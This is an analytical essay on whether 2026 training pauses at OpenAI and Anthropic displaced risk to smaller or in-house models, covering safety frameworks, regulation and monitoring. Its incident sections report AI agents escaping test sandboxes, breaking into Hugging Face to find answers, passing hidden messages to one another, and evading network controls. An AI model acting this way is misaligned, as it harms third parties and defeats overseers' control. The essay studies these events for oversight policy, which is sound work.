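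Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but the computing used for experiments is a separate quantity. Tadepalli calculates that increasing it in step with the gain from AI would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. The calculation gives labor a weight of 0.55 and experimental computing a weight of 0.45:

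P = L^0.55 × E^0.45

Under this formula, tripling P would take about 7.4 times as much effective labor if computing stayed fixed, but only three times as much if computing also tripled.

### What this means for displaced risk

METR's estimate shows how much risk a release delay can leave in place. At twice the old pace, six months of in-house research produces what used to take a year, and the company's staff can do that research whether or not customers have the model. On its own, though, this doesn't count as moving risk to other models, because the research would have continued even if the company had released the model.

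In-house use of a withheld model moves risk to smaller models when a slowdown redirects research toward them. If a company stops training its next flagship but keeps using its current one, researchers who move to smaller models can still use the flagship's help. Tadepalli's formula suggests that this help could speed up research more than the chips a pause frees. Ten percent more computing for experiments would speed up the discovery of better methods by about 4 percent, while a model that made researchers 50 percent more productive would speed it up by 25 percent. Both estimates assume that enough promising experiments remain on the smaller models. A pause could also move the same researchers, with the same AI help, into safety work.

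Current models may speed up safety work less than they speed up work on capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and math, and is harder to apply to questions such as which dangers to test for. A lab could therefore use AI to improve its smaller models faster while people still designed the tests for them at human speed. The gap would be narrower for safety problems that researchers can already measure, because a model can try many fixes and check the results.

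Measuring displacement inside a lab would require knowing how the lab splits its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this split at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

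## How much testing the other models get

OpenAI was not monitoring the research model that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Companies concentrate scrutiny on the models they expect to be dangerous. This is a reasonable use of limited time and staff, but a model the company has underestimated gets less attention than it needs. One such mistake doesn't prove that models other than the flagship regularly get less scrutiny, which the displacement claim requires.

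### When company rules require tests

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and began rewriting it in August 2026. The 2025 version applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold the existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any agent used only by staff that substantially extends what AI can do. A change to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, counts if it makes the earlier test reports out of date. Small updates and distilled models count if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

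The rule for distilled models is partly circular, because a company can't know that a model is unexpectedly capable until it has tested it somehow. Ordinary benchmarks can give a warning, but they may miss a jump in one skill, such as hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

Under a footnote, if a model did not reach the "High" danger level, versions that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This exemption covers less than it once did, because OpenAI has treated its flagships as "High" in biology since GPT-5. When OpenAI derives a model from one of these flagships, it has to decide whether the original's safeguards are still enough.

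Every model that OpenAI's framework covers goes through automated evaluations, but slower work, such as laboratory studies, happens only if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if they are "available and feasible."

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives examples of the slower work. Besides running automated tests, the company had experts probe the model for biological dangers and ran two "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. One trial covered virology protocols and the other a catastrophic biological scenario. Recruiting people for such trials takes time, so a company is unlikely to repeat them for every small model.

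Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a broader Risk Report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The reports are part of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. Version 3.0 of the policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changes the risks if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, according to hugobowne's summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. A smaller model therefore gets a system card on release but would not normally trigger a new discussion of the company's overall risk.

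Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective computing and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its February 2025 revision instead called for regular tests of the company's most powerful models and of any that might represent an exceptional jump.

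The older rules were better suited to catching many small updates that add up to a large change. The newer ones let a company respond to an unexpected jump before a numerical threshold is reached, but they rely more on the company's judgment. Google DeepMind extended its rules for in-house models in September 2025. It now reviews the case that a large internal deployment is safe before deploying a model that has reached one of its danger levels for AI research.

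OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has a narrower scope for in-house use. Its risk process applies to "covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally." OpenAI limits the internal cases to risks from a model circumventing oversight, which is also the example in California's law. An in-house model that could help an employee build a biological weapon but showed no sign of evading control seems to fall outside this clause.

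The Preparedness Framework could still cover that model. OpenAI says it is still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and goes beyond what the law requires. But the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A smaller model is more likely to be capable of harm on the smaller scale.

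### Nine releases compared

Nine models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2025 and 2026 show how these rules work in practice. The sample includes models from each tier but is not random, so it can't show how common each practice is. The 2025 entries come from the companies' system cards and launch statements. "Inherited" means the company relied on its assessment of an earlier model.

| Tier | Model | System card | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside testers |
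|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | o3 (April 2025) | Yes, shared with o4-mini | New | METR, Apollo Research |
| Flagship | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Addendum to GPT-5's card | Partly inherited | None named |
| Flagship | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes | New | UK AI Security Institute |
| Flagship | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Yes | New | METR |
| Smaller | o4-mini (April 2025) | Yes, shared with o3 | New | METR, Apollo Research |
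| Smaller | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No | None published at release | None named |
| Smaller | Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Yes | New | None named at launch |
| Specialized | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Yes | New, including after hostile fine-tuning | Experts reviewed the method |
| Specialized | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Yes | New | METR |

Most of the smaller and specialized models in the sample had their own tests. The clearest contrast is evidence against the displacement claim. OpenAI covered GPT-5.1, a modest update to its flagship, with a short addendum. A week later, it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, with a full system card and an evaluation by METR. The coding model was better at long software tasks and close to the "High" level in hacking, so OpenAI had more reason to examine it. In these cases, the amount of testing depended more on how much more capable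 the model was expected to be than on its place in the product range.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, though it acknowledged some uncertainty about its judgment of the risk. METR, an outside evaluator, tested the new model, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk from automating AI research.

A system card is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny. Companies can run tests without publishing the results, and a card can appear late. Google made its flagship Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. A card can also contain mistakes. Anthropic corrected the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 more than two weeks after release because the card's summary listed the alignment risk as "low" when the company had assessed it as "very low." In August, Anthropic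 raised that assessment to "low."

### GPT-4.1, the model without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, and told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published its updated Preparedness Framework the next day and released o3, a stronger model with a full system card, the day after that.

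OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. When GPT-4.1 joined ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision, saying that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with users and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence." That was a reasonable argument about the model as released, since o3 had not reached the "High" level, but it was weaker for the versions that customers fine-tuned. Customers made many such versions privately, and OpenAI still listed GPT-4.1 for fine-tuning on its price list in November 2026.

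In May 2025 OpenAI set up a public web page for safety test results, including those for GPT-4.1. The page included tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to get around safeguards, but not the full tests for dangerous capabilities. California now requires a public report with each new frontier model, and European Union regulators receive detailed reports on the largest models. A company could still release a model below the size thresholds in these laws without publishing a safety report.

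### When a weaker model can rely on a stronger one's tests

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability. The flagship scores 40, and a smaller model is worse at hacking. The smaller model must also be below 50, so testing it would add little. If the flagship scores 80, knowing that the smaller model is worse doesn't establish whether it is dangerous, because it could score 30 or 70.

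This second case has become more common as flagships have crossed danger thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A weaker model could still be at the "High" level or even, in principle, at "Critical", so OpenAI needs separate evidence about GPT-6.1 Sol, however far it trails Astra.

Even when the flagship is below the threshold, the company has to compare its models on the skill that the threshold covers. A small model with a lower average score could be better at hacking if its training concentrated on code. The flagship's score may also understate its ability. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools and prompts. If the threshold is 50 and the flagship scored 40 but could reach 60 with better tools, its score does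 not prove that a slightly weaker model stays below the threshold.

Tests of a model's abilities carry over to its derivatives better than tests of its behavior do, because a fine-tuned model can become misaligned even if its parent was well behaved. Tests of safeguards carry over only if the safeguards are the same. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model and reports on both in a single system card. A test of what the underlying model knows about biology applies to both, but a test of Fable 5's safety filters doesn't apply to Mythos 5 without them.

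The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of methods for complying with the AI Act, formalizes this reasoning. It lets a company classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

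The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must find no additional way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on simple benchmarks for that risk must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. It must also have no known difference in design, behavior or safeguards likely to increase the risk. If it meets all three, the company doesn't have to hire outside evaluators for that risk.

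These conditions are stricter than OpenAI's footnote because the company has to run at least some tests before it can claim the exemption. They also mean that if a company has halted its flagship because it can't show that the risks are acceptable, it can't use that model as the reference for its smaller ones. It would have to compare them with an older model, and a recent small model may well score higher than the older one.

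### Models that never go on sale

The gap in scrutiny is wider between models that companies sell and models they keep in-house. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release." Model 2 was one of these. Staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, AI agent work and generating data.

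Model 2 was better than Anthropic's flagship at some of the most important work in AI research. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic examined Model 2 closely. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses Model 2 together with Mythos 5 and describes a review process that models go through before internal deployment. The chapter on misalignment runs about sixty pages, from page 17 to the appendix, but only about one page of it covers all the other models. That section, "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2", starts on page 75, one page before the appendix.

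That may be a sensible division. Released models have their own system cards, and if the two strongest models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, weaker ones trained in similar ways probably are too. But Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models to argue that the newest ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. If it missed a problem in the earlier models, its case for the new ones would be weaker.

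A well-tested model can also run with fewer protections in some settings. Citing the same Risk Report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic's contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the filters against bioweapons requests were off. Tests of the public product would not have revealed this, because customers' requests went through the filters. How dangerous this was depends on who the contractors were and what they asked, and neither can be inferred from the number of messages.

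Testing can itself cause harm if the test environment is poorly sealed, as in the Hugging Face breach. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken several kinds of unintended action during evaluations and internal use. In separate cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. A company that responds to displacement by testing more of its in-house models needs secure test environments.

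OpenAI has begun to scrutinize models more before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. These steps address the kind of model that caused the July breach. Their effect on smaller models depends on which runs OpenAI considers "frontier," since it could again underestimate a model it has not tested.

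### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover the largest AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and its amended version closely follows California's SB 53.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
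| Public report on each large model | Not generally required | Yes, at release | Yes, at release |
| In-house use | Probably covered if the model is part of a working system | Confidential risk summaries, normally quarterly | Confidential risk summaries, normally quarterly |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Developers must register | Must notify the Commission of each large model | No | Yes, every two years |

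Both state laws shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The strictest duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes all the companies whose slowdowns made news in 2026.

#### Derivatives

European law treats a company's derivatives of its own models differently from derivatives made by others. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and later training by the same company counts as part of that lifecycle. OpenAI could therefore fine-tune GPT-5 without starting a new legal process, but it would still have to assess and reduce the modified version's risks.

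A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Few will reach that level. For GPT-5, the threshold would be 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score on a math contest with a 26-minute fine-tuning run that used at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost a million times less. The Commission chose computing as the measure because it is easy to measure, but the experiments on narrow fine-tuning show that very little computing can change a model's behavior a great deal.

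Distilled models are harder to classify because they usually have a separate pretraining run. The guidelines require a company to count the computing it used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly available. This partly answers the question Epoch AI left open about small models that learn from large ones. A small model can exceed the European threshold because of the computing a larger "teacher" model used to generate its training data, even if its own training run was modest. It is unclear whether the computing used to train the teacher, which is usually far greater, also counts.

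California counts the computing operations used in a model's original training together with those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If a model is above the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the developer's fine-tuned versions of it are too, and the developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version. Each developer decides what counts as substantial and explains its criteria in its safety framework.

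A distilled model can fall below California's threshold even when its teacher is above it. Some flagships can too. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which is very uncertain, is above the European threshold but below California's. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments rewrote the act to follow California's law, which has no such clause.

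#### In-house use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how these laws apply to models that a company uses itself. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to someone else, so the duty to publish a report begins only at release. Both states also require large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines that word.

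European law is less explicit. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use." Its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. However, a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this interpretation would cover most in-house models that do real work, since staff normally connect them to tools and company software.

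A company could dispute that reading, because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the same recital leaves out models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not count as scientific research. They do not fully resolve whether a developer owes regulators a detailed report on an in-house model. They write that regulators would mostly see a high-level description of the company's safety process for such models, because detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market. But if the recital treats a working in-house model as being on the market, its developer should owe a detailed report as well. The answer would matter for a model such as Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily and had no plans to sell.

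### Three gaps in the law, and what has changed

Kwon and Casper described the law as it stood in January 2026 and identified three gaps. It is unclear how far the rules cover in-house models, assessments at fixed times can't keep up with models that change continuously, and regulators depend on companies to tell them which models exist. All three gaps have since narrowed somewhat, mostly because companies changed their own practices.

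It is still unclear which models the law itself covers. "Extensively" would surely cover Model 2, whose developer says its staff use it "heavily," but it is less clear whether it would cover an experimental model that a few dozen researchers use for a month. The phrase "in some cases" in OpenAI's 2026 framework leaves the same question open. The company's monitoring rule for models at Sol's level or above is more definite, because it applies whether or not OpenAI plans to sell them.

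Anthropic's reports are the clearest example of the timing problem. The August Risk Report covered events up to July 15 and appeared on August 14. If the next report covers the period to mid-January and also takes a month to publish, the public might wait seven months for an account of a model that staff began using on July 16. Smaller models have often caught up with an earlier flagship in less time. However, a release that makes a big advance would prompt an earlier discussion, and Anthropic can publish separate reports on incidents, as it did in October.

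Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March, its abilities may have changed substantially, though no single update was large enough to require a new report. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires companies to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets access to more tools. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. In both cases, the company judges whether a change is large enough to require an update.

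Continuous monitoring suits a model that changes every day better. OpenAI's new system checks every token that a monitored model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It can catch a model that misbehaves after an update nobody thought worth testing. But it detects only what the model does, so it can't show that an update has made the model able to design a weapon if nobody has asked it to design one.

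Regulators still know little about models that companies keep to themselves. These models don't get the attention that released models get from users, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants. California and New York receive summaries of a company's risk assessments without the underlying test data, and neither state's law provides an independent way to check them. New York's register will identify developers but not their in-house models. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York's law has no equivalent protection.

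The problem is hard to solve with stronger government powers alone. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials would first have to know which developer to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company.

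Private evaluators have gained more access than regulators. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewer. The Trust is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance. That autumn, METR assessed Anthropic's research pace using internal data that no state regulator receives under these laws, though Anthropic could still limit what METR checked and published.

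### How well companies examine their best models

A company can rate its flagship's risk as low without having ruled out serious problems in it. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic bases much of its case about misalignment on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that claim is right, Anthropic can treat the absence of observed severe misbehavior as evidence that little exists, but this evidence is much weaker if the claim is wrong.

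Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 and Model 2, the models at the center of the Risk Report, might have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends. Anthropic also acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations, where it could be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating in August because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

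If the strongest models are safe because their ability to evade oversight is limited, weaker models are safe for the same reason, for now. This makes light testing of a much smaller model easier to defend. But smaller models may improve enough within a few months that this no longer holds, so a company that relied on it would have to keep checking what its smaller models can do.

Weak scrutiny of the flagship also lowers the displacement ratio, D, which favors slowing down. In the earlier worked example, scrutiny removed 80 percent of the hazard from the flagship and half from the research models, and a slowdown that sent half the freed activity to research models had D = 1.17. If scrutiny removes only 60 percent of the flagship's hazard, the flagship's remaining risk doubles from 2 to 4 and D falls to about 0.59. If the company has also overestimated its scrutiny of research models, and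 that scrutiny removes only 25 percent of their hazard, D rises again to about 0.84. The slowdown still reduces total risk in that case, because the flagship was more dangerous than the company believed.

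## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic paused some of its training once. Each time, AI agents had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems during testing or training. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run on hold after its first pause ended.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Where the freed effort went |
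|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks from late July | RL on its latest models meant for sale | Product work and most research | Securing research systems, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run, until August 28 | That run and some other large ones for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tests of model behavior and safeguards |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk RL tasks and hacking tests for unreleased models | Lower-risk RL | Real-time monitoring, stronger isolation |
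| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and in-house tool use for its most capable models | Sales to customers | Repairing network controls and testing them |

### The July incident

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by testing them in sealed environments without their usual safeguards. In July 2026, agents taking one of these tests reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the intrusion started on July 8 and the break-in took place on July 11–13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

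The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

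OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut the service down. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7, one day before the intrusion began. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know that agents in separate tests had been leaving messages for one another.

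None of the pauses had begun by then, so displacement can't have caused the breach. The breach is relevant to the other two parts of the displacement claim, because it shows that a research model can get too little scrutiny and that such a model can do real damage.

### How the models were related to Astra

An internal research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, had no plans to release it, and let only a few employees use it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship product that summer.

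Safeguards therefore differed by setting as well as by model. Customers used Sol with filters and standing instructions that the test version lacked. After the incident, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during this test.

OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and its technical report is consistent with that. But on July 19, in a separate test, a research model from Astra's family used access that earlier agents had left behind to take administrator control of some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this model is distinct from Astra and had different post-training, which shapes much of a model's behavior. The report doesn't explain how the main research model was related to Astra. It mentions a link to Astra only for the July 19 model, which it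 calls "a different internal-only model." This suggests that the main model came from another family but doesn't prove it.

OpenAI's first response took model lineage into account. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work with the main research model's family and locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. It then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut that down on July 29, so even a company that owned every model in the family needed several days to find them all.

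Including the derivatives made sense. OpenAI found that probing of systems outside the assigned task had become more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model, and versions made from that model could have inherited the behavior. But OpenAI also found unauthorized communication between agents in the training of some other models, so shutting down one family could not remove the whole problem.

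OpenAI based its longer-lasting rules mainly on capability. From August 7, it required the strictest security for work with Astra or with models specialized in hacking, and for all other hacking-related work. It set the threshold for its new monitoring at Sol's capability level. These rules would cover a distant relative of the July model if it were capable enough, but not because of its ancestry.

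### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time. The two-week RL pause was narrower. OpenAI said it applied to "our latest models intended for deployment," which would exclude research models like the one behind the breach. This probably made little difference, because OpenAI had stopped that model separately.

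On August 7 OpenAI made a second decision, this time because of Astra's possible hacking ability. According to Axios, early tests suggested that the model might reach the "Critical" level, so the company slowed its development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI also halted any Astra work that didn't meet its new controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Safety and alignment work moved to secure systems first, and on August 18 a "significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting to move.

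In the week after August 7, across the RL work OpenAI analyzed, other models gained about 85 percent as many chips as Astra lost. The first part of the displacement claim appears to be true for that week.

The other two parts are more doubtful. If 85 percent of the activity moved to other models, those models would need about 1.18 times as much remaining risk per chip as the Astra work they replaced to cancel the safety gain (0.85 × 1.18 ≈ 1). That seems unlikely, because the Astra jobs OpenAI stopped were the ones that didn't meet its security standard. The new monitoring requirement for RL also covered any replacement model at Sol's level or above. The risk from weaker models is harder to judge, because the requirement didn't apply to them and OpenAI hasn't published how many of the chips went to them.

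The large RL run stayed on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to study model behavior and check its safeguards. These smaller runs were partly safety work and were under stricter controls than before the incident, so their continuation is weak evidence that the pause moved risk to less-examined models.

OpenAI then resumed work in the opposite order to the one displacement would predict. It restarted its largest run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

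### What Astra's delay meant for customers

Delaying Astra kept customers on GPT-5.6 Sol for longer. Sol was worse at hacking than Astra but easier to misuse in OpenAI's tests. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting ways to cheat. In that test, Sol without its customer safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did.

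Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of the requests and Astra 8.5 percent. Roughly, if attackers made the same requests to both models, Astra would be more dangerous only if each success with it did about five times as much harm as one with Sol. It might, because Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

This comparison leaves out the separate filters that OpenAI runs on both models. It also uses the version of Astra that OpenAI was preparing to release in September, after weeks of work on its safeguards. An early August version would probably have refused fewer of these requests. The delay may have left customers with a less cautious model for a few weeks, but it gave OpenAI time to make Astra safer.

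### The cost of wider monitoring

The system first checks the model's internal activity at every token it produces. It passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

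Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for inference, which means running a model. Suppose a pause frees 10 units of computing and the company begins monitoring other work that uses 50 units of inference. The monitoring would use all 10 freed units, leaving none for additional training. The actual increase varies considerably from one job to another.

The threshold could also shift some work to models below it. A researcher who chooses a model just below Sol's level avoids the monitoring requirement and saves about a sixth of the total inference cost, or 20 units out of 120. There is no public evidence that researchers have done this. As OpenAI's cheaper models improve, more of them will pass the threshold unless the company raises it.

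OpenAI's wider monitoring is strong evidence against the assumption that scrutiny stays on the flagship while work moves to other models. However, OpenAI might have widened its monitoring after the breach even without a pause.

### Anthropic's pause

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An error in an outside organization's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

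According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused only its higher-risk RL practice environments for unreleased models. Fortune described the response more broadly, as a pause in training these models. Most RL had resumed by August 31, while some environments were waiting for human review or an improved monitoring filter. Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

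During the pause, Anthropic built a filter for its tests that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It made a similar filter for RL, adjusted so that training wouldn't reward a model for evading it. It also moved high-risk hacking tests to better-isolated systems and extended after-the-fact monitoring to most of its other in-house uses of frontier models as agents.

Anthropic paused particular environments rather than a whole model, so an unreleased model could continue training on lower-risk tasks and any freed chips could have stayed with it. Anthropic hasn't published how it used any freed chips, so the first part of the displacement claim remains untested here. The wider monitoring is evidence against the second part, and there is no public evidence that the pause increased the danger from other models.

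Anthropic did not disclose the pause until the end of August. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Its pause had probably already begun. Anyone looking for displacement then would have treated Anthropic as a company that hadn't slowed down.

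#### The 150 engineers

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff to security began months before the pause. In early April, it started a company-wide security effort because Mythos had become a likely target for skilled attackers and the company's own use of AI agents was growing fast. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

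Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The transfers came too early for the summer pause to have freed the engineers, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered both together and could give that impression. The transfers do show that a lab can move many product staff into security when its leaders prioritize it.

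Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, though training did not have to stop. Even in its main training program, the company had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and the flawed ones could teach models to cheat. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

Anthropic later tested how much harm such flaws could do. It trained an Opus-class model, a tier below Mythos, on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Repairing faulty environments could therefore make both flagships and smaller models safer, if the company trains both on the repaired versions.

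### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI model training on a search task found a gap in the company's network controls and sent queries to a public chatbot. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

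OpenAI stopped the run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, according to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An OpenAI employee described the pause more broadly, writing that "all inference" for these models had stopped. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so the pause must have applied to OpenAI's own work.

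TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identifies the model as an internal research model. The statement refers to "all other" work on the most capable models, which implies that this model was one of them. Neither account establishes whether it shared a lineage with Astra, and the pause again depended on capability.

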